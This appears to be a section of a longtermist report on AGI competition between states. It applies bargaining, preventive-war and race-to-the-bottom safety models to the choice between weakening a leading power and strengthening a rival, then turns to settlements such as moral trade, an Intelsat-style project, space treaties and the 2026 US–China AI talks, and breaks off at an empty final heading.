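War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree about their chances of winning should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may fail. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a rising power cannot credibly promise restraint once it is stronger, so a declining power may attack while it still has the advantage.

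Suppose A and B will eventually divide 100 units of long-run resources. If they fought today, A would have a 60% chance of winning everything, and each side would lose 5 units whoever won. A can expect 55 units from a war and B can expect 35, so both would prefer a peaceful split of 60 to 40. But B is growing, and in ten years B will have a 60% chance of winning. It could then expect 55 units from a war and would refuse to settle for less, leaving A with at most 45. A can expect 55 by fighting now, so it does better by not waiting.

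B could promise to let A keep 60 units forever, and might be sincere. But nobody could hold a stronger B to its promise, and different people may be leading B by then. In this example, A is tempted to attack early whenever the expected shift in the odds is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. The shift is 20 points and the combined losses are 10.

In an ordinary dispute, B could make up for its future strength with concessions today. That is harder when the stakes lie in the distant future, because ten years of better trade terms are poor compensation for permanently losing star systems.

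Both strategies can create this problem. In the three-actor example, A starts with 60 units of power and B with 25. If the odds of winning match relative power, A has about a 71% chance of beating B. Destroying 20 of A's units lowers this to about 62%, while giving B 20 more units instead lowers it to about 57%. If the two sides' combined losses from a war were equivalent to 10 percentage points, A would have reason to fight to prevent B's growth, a shift of about 13 points, but not to prevent its own weakening, a shift of about 9. Strengthening B is therefore not necessarily safer, even though it is less hostile.

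Weakening A has other dangers. It lowers A's chance of beating C from 80% to about 73%, which gives A more reason to fear C as well, whereas strengthening B leaves those odds unchanged. An embargo that takes years to work gives A time to attack, while sudden sabotage gives no warning but may provoke retaliation. If A can repair the damage, it becomes the rising power, and B's leaders might want to fight before A recovers, for much the same reason that Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union before it had atomic bombs.

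A's leaders will act on what they expect, which may be wrong. Even if no AI could ever disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack because it feared that a rival was about to build one that could. The political scientist Karl Mueller discusses this danger in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) and describes three ways to avert such attacks: protecting AI projects so that an attack looks futile, threatening to retaliate, and offering reassurance, for example through openness or shared technology. Threats are less effective against covert sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection can undermine reassurance, because A cannot inspect a project that B has hidden.

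### Whether parity or preponderance keeps the peace

Both strategies would lower A's share of world power from 60% to 50%, so it matters whether war is more likely between equals. Some balance-of-power theorists think parity keeps the peace because neither side can expect an easy victory. Others think, as described earlier, that preponderance (a large lead for one side) can keep the peace, because evenly matched rivals can both believe they would win.

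The historical evidence is mixed. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey (1972) compared how concentrated power was among the major powers with how much war those states fought between 1820 and 1965. They found that a more even spread of power went with less war in the nineteenth century but more war in the twentieth.

The best-known evidence for preponderance comes from A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler's *The War Ledger* (1980). In the cases they examined, the strongest states fought major wars against each other only when they were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other, and even then only about half the time. Organski and Kugler believed a challenger's satisfaction with the existing order also mattered, which may help explain why the United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war. But there have been very few such transitions, and different ways of measuring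 power could change which ones count.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 1996 that the risk of war depends on whether states' shares of the benefits, such as territory and influence, match their shares of power, so neither parity nor preponderance is safe in itself. Suppose states A and B divide 100 units of benefits. If A has 60 units and would win a war 60% of the time, neither side gains by fighting. If A has 60 units but the odds are even, B can expect 45 units from a war (50 minus 5 lost in the fighting), compared with the 40 it has now. B would then have a reason to fight unless A gave up at least 5 units.

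This suggests that moving towards parity can be more dangerous than parity itself. If A made concessions as B grew, B would have less reason to start a war. But A might still attack early to avoid making those concessions.

### How nuclear weapons change the calculation

Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive. If A and B each expected to lose 45 of the 100 units, their combined expected loss would be 90 points, and neither a 13-point nor a 20-point shift would justify an attack. This may be one reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, although they came close.

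Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that AGI will probably not end this mutual vulnerability. To attack safely, a country would have to disable nearly all of its enemy's weapons on the first attempt, using a plan it had never tested under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield might not protect the attacker, because the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities. Fearon therefore sees little reason to panic about who builds AGI first. He is more worried that AGI will help terrorists and other small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

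LawAI also argues that nuclear deterrence, rather than AGI itself, remains the most important element of the AGI race. If this is right, a nuclear-armed A could tolerate more growth by B than the non-nuclear example implies, because B could not safely conquer it. But deterrence does not protect a B without nuclear weapons or reliable nuclear allies, and a nuclear threat may not be believable against a rival that claims distant resources without attacking anyone. Fearon warns that if AI makes existing nuclear forces look vulnerable, states may rush to build new ones, which could itself be dangerous.

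### A race that trades safety for speed

Actors could avoid war and still cause a catastrophe by rushing. Several researchers have modeled this danger mathematically. Their models show what follows from their assumptions but do not measure the risk of any real race. Nobody has observed countries racing to AGI from start to finish, and terms such as "safety" and "enmity" have no agreed units.

The best-known model comes from Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance equals its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest performance wins. Its technology works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, so a safety level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster.

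The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 minus enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins and a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win by choosing slightly less than 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower and losing only 0.3 (half of 0.6), so the follower would cut its safety to win. To prevent this, the leader has to choose a safety level of 0.4 or below. At 0.4, the follower would need a level below 0.2 to win, which would be worth no more than losing. In general, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity,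 up to a maximum of 1.

Closing the gap therefore makes the race more dangerous. With enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from zero at a gap of 0.5 or more to 40% at 0.3, 60% at 0.2 and 100% when the teams are equal. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, describes the result as a race to the bottom on safety.

In this model, closing the gap has the same effect whether someone weakens the leader or strengthens the follower. If B is 0.3 behind A, help worth 0.1 to B raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 60% and gains B nothing, because A still wins. Help worth 0.6 puts B 0.3 ahead, so B wins and the chance of disaster returns to 40%. A little help is therefore worse than none, and the danger peaks when B draws level with A.

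### When luck and secrecy affect the race

The original model is unrealistic in assuming that any lead in performance guarantees a win, since a team with slightly worse computers may have a better idea. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model and calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance gives a large advantage in the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the better performer has about a 62% chance of winning if decisiveness is 5, and about 88% if it is 20.

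The next table illustrates this for a race in which both sides know each other's capabilities. Its figures are calculated from the model's equations, with enmity set to 0.5, and do not come from the paper.

| Decisiveness | B's position | B's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 behind | 40% | 15% |
| 5 | Level | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.2 behind | 20% | 64% |
| 20 | Level | 50% | 80% |
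| No luck involved | 0.2 behind | 0% | 60% |
| No luck involved | Level | 50% | 100% |

Helping B catch up with A makes disaster certain when luck plays no part, but it is a much more reasonable bet when luck matters. With a decisiveness of 5, it raises B's chance of winning by ten percentage points and the chance of disaster by five. If the winner takes everything, and A and B produce values of 0.1 and 0.8 as in the share model, the expected value of the future rises from about 0.30 to 0.36.

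An earlier draft of the paper, Emery, Park and Trager's *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests that whoever is ahead in an AI race will probably win if progress comes mainly from running known methods on more computers. The outcome is less predictable if progress depends on a new algorithm that nobody has found yet. Chip controls would therefore affect the outcome most when progress depends mainly on computing power, which is also when a close race is most dangerous.

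Secrecy can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart in capability can relax, while states that learn they are close may drastically cut safety to get ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that, when enmity was high, a race could be more dangerous if all teams knew each other's capabilities than if each knew only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this is true only in highly decisive races, where a small lead matters a lot, and that openness otherwise makes the race safer. A longtermist would therefore want to know how close A and B are, and how decisive their race is, before encouraging them to inspect each other's laboratories.

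The original model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing country could release a dangerous system too. The race is more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter, both because weaker teams tend to take fewer precautions and because each side has less incentive to be careful when its safety depends on somebody else's choices. A longtermist who helps several countries develop advanced AI should therefore consider how all of them will behave, even if the best one seems likely to win.

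### The frustrated laggard

The follower in the first model never gambles, because the leader cuts its own safety just enough to make gambling pointless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, describes a longer race in which a follower may gamble. Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge, and in every period each has some chance of rising to the next level. A state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

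The laggard's decision depends on its hostility and how good its existing technology is. Suppose it expects to lose unless it acts now. If it uses its best technology, it has a 39% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a 50% chance of achieving nothing and then losing. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −0.8 because the two states are bitter enemies. The gamble is worth −0.11 − 0.5 × 0.8, or −0.51, which is better than −0.8, so the laggard takes it.

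If losing were worth only −0.2, the gamble would be worth −0.21 and the laggard would wait. It would also wait if the states were bitter enemies but its technology had only a 2% chance of winning, because the gamble would then be worth about −0.81. (This is a simplified version of the decision. In the full model, the laggard may also catch up by waiting.)

Catching up can make a laggard more cautious if it would otherwise gamble, because with more knowledge it could achieve the same performance with, say, a 1% chance of disaster instead of 11%. But if the laggard was not willing to gamble, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because both sides then have a realistic chance of winning and a reason to act first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore concludes that a close race is safer than an uneven one when the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, but that an uneven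 race is safer when hostility is only moderate or the laggard is weak.

In the model, safety research can also raise the overall risk by encouraging states to use technology they would otherwise have avoided. In one example with low enmity, the safest possible outcome has the laggard holding back if its best technology has between a 17% and a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time. Below about 17%, both states always use their most powerful versions. Research that lowered the danger from 18% to 16% could therefore increase the overall risk. Longtermists who share safety research with A or B should be wary of small improvements that make a dangerous system seem just safe enough to use.

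### What the race models imply for the two strategies

If A leads and B is a close follower, either strategy narrows the gap. This raises the risk in the first model, and usually also in the version with luck when both sides know where they stand. In the Stafford model it can lower the risk, but only if B is already capable and desperate enough to gamble. A longtermist should therefore expect helping B to make the race more dangerous if B seems careful and fairly relaxed about A winning, but might help B catch up if B seems about to deploy a system it barely understands.

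If B leads, both strategies widen the gap. Weakening A then usually makes the race safer, provided that A falls too far behind for gambling to be worthwhile. A smaller setback could leave A able to win only by cutting corners on safety. American controls on chips for China carry this risk because they restrain a hostile follower that remains highly capable. The models do not show whether China is far enough behind that gambling would not be worthwhile.

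Either strategy can also change enmity, and more enmity never lowers the risk in these models. If sabotage makes A's leaders believe that defeat would mean their destruction, they may cut more corners on safety, whatever their position in the race. Open growth by B would usually cause less enmity. Stafford and colleagues caution other countries against treating their model as an instruction to help one side. They suggest that reducing hostility or discouraging both sides from deploying the technology might work better.

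Helping a larger number of countries could make a technology race less safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more competitors moves its resources from safety to speed. A group of middle powers might therefore do better to build one joint project than to start ten separate ones. The same paper describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms approach a shared danger. They can keep racing indefinitely when the danger is low, but not when it is high enough. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to slow down together.

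In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race by analysing the choices of 338 people who played an online-style game in pairs. Players chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying.

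Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players did not behave more safely when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, players seemed more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had, and less likely when they were ahead. The second pattern was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

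This only weakly supports the idea that laggards gamble. The patterns came from exploratory analysis, so another experiment is needed to confirm them. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a government that deployed an unsafe AI could harm everyone. A cabinet with months to decide might behave differently from individuals playing for small payments.

### Games of acceleration and sabotage

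Two RAND papers examine when states would choose to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. One of them is certain to build AGI first. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first, but if either accelerates, the technology is more dangerous for both.

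Let W be the value of being first, L the value of being second, c the shared cost of acceleration, and x the chance that a country still comes first if only its rival accelerates. Acceleration is the best choice whatever the other country does if

(0.5 − x) × (W − L) > c.

Suppose W is 100, L is 40 and x is 0.3, so the left side is 12. If c is 10, two cautious countries can each expect 70. A country that accelerates alone can expect 72, so both are tempted to accelerate, and they end up with 60 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If c is 20, a country would rather stay cautious than accelerate alone, because accelerating alone gives it an expected 62. But if its rival accelerates, the country can expect 50 by accelerating too and only 38 by staying cautious. The countries can therefore keep to a safe agreement if they trust each other,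 but may still race if they do not.

Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries receive smaller benefits until it does. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. It also helps if each country can detect when the other breaks the agreement and respond by accelerating. In the model, the countries are equally strong, agree about the dangers and know the same facts. It therefore doesn't directly cover a gap between A and B, but it shows that a smaller difference between first and second place makes restraint more attractive. A pact in which the leader shares its discoveries could reduce that difference.

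*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, a country that accelerates may be harming even its own interests. Racing also makes cooperation on safety research harder and encourages secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

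In the other RAND paper, Root allows the two countries to sabotage each other. Both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both do. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would deter states from seeking dominance, but in Root's game the states carry out the sabotage.

The danger grows when Root adds repeated rounds, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce. It is surprising that repetition adds to the danger, because players who expect to meet again can often cooperate by threatening to punish cheating. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Sabotage to weaken A is unlikely to stay one-sided, since A would usually have the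 same reasons to sabotage B.

### Making it less important to be first

Several of these dangers come from the belief that the loser will be at the winner's mercy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make itself harder to dominate, whoever builds AGI first. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly improving AI-enabled forces. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. They model it on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

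Greater resilience might weaken the incentive to race. In the RAND acceleration game, if it raised the value of second place from 40 to 60, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 12 to 8. That is less than the shared loss of 10, so caution would be a stable choice for both countries. In *Racing to the Precipice*, halving enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety level from 0.25 to 0.5 when the gap is 0.2. Resilience could also discourage preventive war. In the first example in this section, raising each side's losses from war from 5 points to 12 would bring combined losses to 24, more than the 20-point shift that made an attack attractive.

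These benefits depend on both sides becoming more secure. If only B became more secure, A would still fear coming second and might still attack or cut corners. Longtermists who support B could therefore have reason to welcome some improvements in A's defences, such as protecting its power stations from cyberattacks, even though these make A stronger in absolute terms. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

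Defences that do not alarm rivals may be hard to build. Drones that could destroy an invading army might also support an invasion, and software that finds weaknesses in B's own networks could find them in A's. Governments would also have to prepare for weapons that do not exist yet. Resilience on Earth would not protect B's share of space if A used a lead in AI to claim most of the solar system, so being first in AI could still matter a great deal to anyone who cares about the long run.

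## Dividing power by agreement

Weakening A and strengthening B both leave the two sides competing for the future. A and B could instead agree on how to divide it, or on rules for dividing it later. They don't need to share values to want an agreement, because competing for the future, like fighting a war, can destroy what both want.

### Why rivals might prefer to settle

Suppose A and B can split the resources of the long-run future 60 to 40, or fight for all of them. A fight has a 20% chance of destroying everything. If it doesn't, A has a 60% chance of winning. A can therefore expect 48% of the resources from fighting (60% of 80%), and B 32%. The split gives A 12 percentage points more than it would expect from fighting, and B eight more. Any split that gives A between 48% and 68% would be better for both than a fight.

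A longtermist who wants B to have everything should also prefer the split. If A and B produce values of 0.1 and 0.8 per unit of share, as in the share model, the split yields a future 38% as valuable as the best feasible one, compared with about 30% for the fight.

These figures assume that neither side minds risk, but most rulers probably do. If a ruler's satisfaction rises with the square root of his share, so that four times as much territory is only twice as satisfying, A would accept a guaranteed 23% rather than fight, and B would accept 10%. They would then have far more possible deals to choose from, which would also give them more to disagree about.

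Overconfidence can rule out a deal. Suppose neither side minds risk, A believes it would win 80% of the time, and B believes its own chance is 50%. A will then demand at least 64% of the future and B at least 40%. These demands total 104%, so no division can satisfy both.

### Whether values will converge

A and B would have much less to fight over if they eventually came to want the same future. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They call this WAM-convergence, for widespread, accurate and motivational. If it were likely, even a global dictator might well produce an excellent future, and it would matter much less whether A or B came out ahead.

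Moorhouse and MacAskill do not expect people's moral views to converge. People with very different worldviews agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, but partly because these things are useful for almost any purpose. With much better technology, people could pursue their ultimate aims directly, and those aims might have little in common. Someone who cares only about pleasure might want to turn minds into something like undifferentiated bliss, which someone who cares about satisfying preferences could find nearly worthless. They compare moral reflection to a walk in which two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

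Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If B's values spread to A because B was strong, that would be equally poor evidence that the values were correct.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which may cause much moral disagreement. But politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and A's leaders could do the same with AI. Great wealth might not make them generous either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

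Their main argument applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If such truths exist, most people may find them alien and not be motivated by them, or people may avoid learning them for fear of having to change. If they don't exist, people who start from different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two committed classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

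### Trade between value systems

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in a minority with accurate values that trades with everyone else. They imagine a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. People can also trade for moral reasons. In an example from *Moral trade*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greg cares more about animals and Paul cares more about poverty. Paul could become a vegetarian if Greg donated to anti-poverty charities in return, and both would think the world had improved.

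Groups could make similar trades over galaxies. One group might want a common-sense utopia and be satisfied with the Milky Way, while another might want as much happiness as possible and take all the other galaxies. Each would get almost everything it wanted.

Suppose A's leaders care mainly about the region around Earth. It contains 1% of all resources, but they value it at 80 points out of 100 and everything else at 20. B values all resources equally. If A and B divide every region 60 to 40, A gets 60 points and B gets 40. If A takes the whole region around Earth and B takes the rest, A gets 80 points and B gets 99. Both sides do better under the second division, even though B is weaker and gets nearly all the territory. A longtermist who found a trade like this could do more good than one who moved 20 units of power.

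The gains shrink if both sides want as much of everything as possible. They might still find a use of resources that satisfies both. If one side values bliss and the other wisdom, for example, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But if each side's ideal use of resources is very specific, a compromise may achieve little more than letting each side use its own share. Similar views can even be harder to reconcile than different ones. Two groups that each want to fill the stars with worship of their own god may have less to offer each other than either could offer a group devoted to nature.

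It therefore matters how many resources people with accurate values control before trade begins. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be roughly ten times as common among people with nearly unlimited wants as in the general population. On that guess, if one person in a thousand were an altruist of the right kind, these altruists would make up only about 1% of those competing for distant galaxies. MacAskill once thought the expected value of a surviving future was less than 1% of what it could be, but after working through these arguments he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

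### When trade fails

Threats could undo these gains. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gave her some of his resources. Whether or not he complied, Bob would probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed. Good actors could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat, as in Christiano's example of a group that threatens to destroy everything.

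Even a few threats could do enormous damage if carried out. Suppose a resource spent on causing harm does ten times as much bad as it would otherwise do good. If people spent 5% of all resources on carrying out threats, the harm would cancel more than half the good produced by the other 95%. At 10%, the harm would exceed the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing such threats is worth a great deal of effort, but they are not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that prevented them, or that such a system would last.

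Concentrated power is another obstacle, because a small ruling group may not include anyone with accurate values. If one person in a thousand has them and ten people chosen at random divide the future, the chance that at least one of the ten has them is about 1%. With 5,000 people, it is over 99%. Real rulers are not chosen at random, and the way they are selected probably lowers the chance further. This is a reason to avoid dominance by either A or B, and to favour any settlement that leaves many groups with something to trade.

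Spreading power widely does not guarantee good trades either. A majority could ban something that it cared little about but a minority valued greatly. B may also be able to buy more from A's leaders today than after AI has made them a million times richer, because people who are not yet rich may settle for health, security and comfort, but start to want galaxies once they have these.

### An AGI project modelled on Intelsat

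Countries could share control of a decisive technology while they are building it. MacAskill's preferred model is Intelsat, an international organisation founded to create and own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, argues that Intelsat benefited both the United States and its allies more than a purely American project would have. The paper presents Intelsat as a useful addition to the usual comparisons with the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory, because AGI's main uses will probably be commercial.

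In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill attributes most of the benefit of such a project to two features: it would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and it would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. In his design, a small group of democracies would found the project and vote in proportion to their investment, with the United States holding 52%. Members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project, guard its secrets closely, and spread control over its computers and models among themselves.

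With 52% of the votes, the United States could win any decision that needed only a simple majority. The check on American power would therefore depend on whether the most important decisions required larger majorities and whether other members could actually withhold computers or models. But if the American share were much smaller, the United States might prefer to build AGI alone.

The project would also do more to settle the division of power among allies than between rivals. If B and its allies founded it, A would see a bloc that intended to build AGI first and stop everyone else from doing so. The founders would need to offer A something, much as the entente strategy offers rivals a share of AI's benefits. A commenter on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suspected that a multilateral project could not stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make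 the project undesirable. More members mean more places to steal the technology from, although a country that has joined has less reason to steal it.

### Limits on claiming space

Nearly all long-run resources are in space, so governments could bargain over them directly. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids states to claim sovereignty over any part of space, but it does not clearly settle who owns resources extracted there. American law has let American companies keep the resources they extract since 2015. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called for an international system to govern mining, but no country that launches its own astronauts has ratified it.

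A new treaty could ban claims outside the solar system until an agreed date, cap any one country's share, or fix the shares in advance. In this section's opening example, A would accept any share above 48% to avoid a fight, so it might agree to a cap of 50%. It would have no reason to accept a cap of 30% unless B offered A something else of value.

Governments may find it easier to agree to divide power before they know who will lead. Suppose governments A and B each think they are equally likely to end up with 80% of space or 20%. If their satisfaction rises with the square root of their share, each would accept a guaranteed 45% instead of taking that gamble, so both would prefer an even split. Once A's rockets were clearly ahead, A would no longer want an even split.

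Enforcement would be difficult. Nobody could recall a probe that had left at close to the speed of light, so inspectors would have to watch launch sites and the huge power stations that such probes would need. If territory in space turned out to be easier to defend than to attack, a country that cheated could also keep whatever it reached. Other countries would have to punish it on Earth or launch their own probes at once, which would end the treaty.

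### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

A pact might also bring its members enough benefit along the way to make up for its burdens. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race between a leading country and a laggard. Research brings each country useful discoveries, but it can also cause accidents that harm both. At some unknown point, a discovery will produce transformative AI, giving the first country to reach it a lasting advantage.

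Under the pact, the laggard stops researching the dangerous technology. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it shares an older discovery with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing. The leader gains because it is certain to reach the transformative technology first. The laggard gains because it keeps receiving tested knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

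The leader could not keep the laggard out of the race with money alone. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and start racing again. If the leader paid in instalments, the laggard would fall further behind each year until it could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible.

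The pact may hold only when the gap between leader and laggard falls within a narrow range. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works if the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard that is only one behind would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader breaks the pact because it no longer fears being overtaken. The range may differ in other cases. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race anyway, and when they are worth too much, no gap is safe. High stakes can help because the leader has more to lose if the laggard overtakes it.

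This affects both of the report's main strategies. An embargo that pushed a laggard from two steps behind to three could destroy a deal that both sides wanted. Help that brought a distant laggard closer might make the leader willing to negotiate, but too much help would make the laggard prefer to race.

In the model, the pact can survive imperfect monitoring. *The IAEA Solution* presents this as an advantage of sharing knowledge, and a laggard would find it hard to hide the hiring and equipment that large-scale cheating requires. For longtermists, a more serious weakness is that the pact settles who wins. If A leads, B gives up the technology that could decide the whole future in return for A's older discoveries, and the pact doesn't oblige A to share anything after it wins. B would need a separate guarantee about how A would use its victory. Longtermists have much more reason to support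 the pact if B leads.

### The Baruch Plan

The best-known attempt to put a decisive technology under international control began in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all nuclear activities dangerous to world security, and inspect the rest. No great power could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

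The Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto and reverse the order, so that states would ban and destroy nuclear weapons before they worked out the controls. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not realistically go ahead without Soviet consent.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, draw from the period the encouraging lesson that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence. The vote supports this, since ten countries backed the plan. But the plan also needed the support of the country most likely to build a bomb next, which it did not get.

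The order of concessions was a large part of the problem. Baruch's version required the Soviets to open their territory and stop their bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet version required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. Even after full disarmament, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb and the Soviets would not. Stalin, whose scientists were already at work, might have rejected any terms, but one failure cannot show that better terms would also have failed.

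The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required far less of the strongest states than Baruch's proposal had, and it was more successful. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear power. Stafford and Trager report that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. They acknowledge that alliances, including American ones, also helped, and critics worry that civilian help has sometimes spread weapons technology. The strongest states kept their weapons while promising to negotiate about disarmament, so the treaty reduced a shared danger without making power more equal.

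### Talks and pacing proposals in 2026

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, the two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, open a channel for reporting AI incidents and talk again in November. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent suggested they might discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. He later added the testing of advanced models before release as a possible topic.

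Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke more vaguely of keeping AI under human control and mentioned no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. Neither side published rules or a way to check compliance.

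Rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. After the meeting, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). If both governments believe this, they are in a winner-takes-all contest, the most dangerous kind in the race models, and neither will be eager to accept second place.

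Amodei, who had earlier proposed the entente strategy, also called in September for AI companies and governments to control the pace of development. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* recommended placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that Trump replied that the United States could not let China take the lead.

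By early December, the most concrete result was domestic. Companies in a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. These steps may make American AI safer, but they do not limit how fast it develops, and China is not a party to them.

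The talks with China are a weak test of whether rivals can divide power by agreement, because neither government offered to give up anything it badly wanted. But they suggest that two hostile powers can discuss accidents, terrorism and human control of weapons during a race. A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi was due later in December.

### Broken promises, permanent shares and extortion

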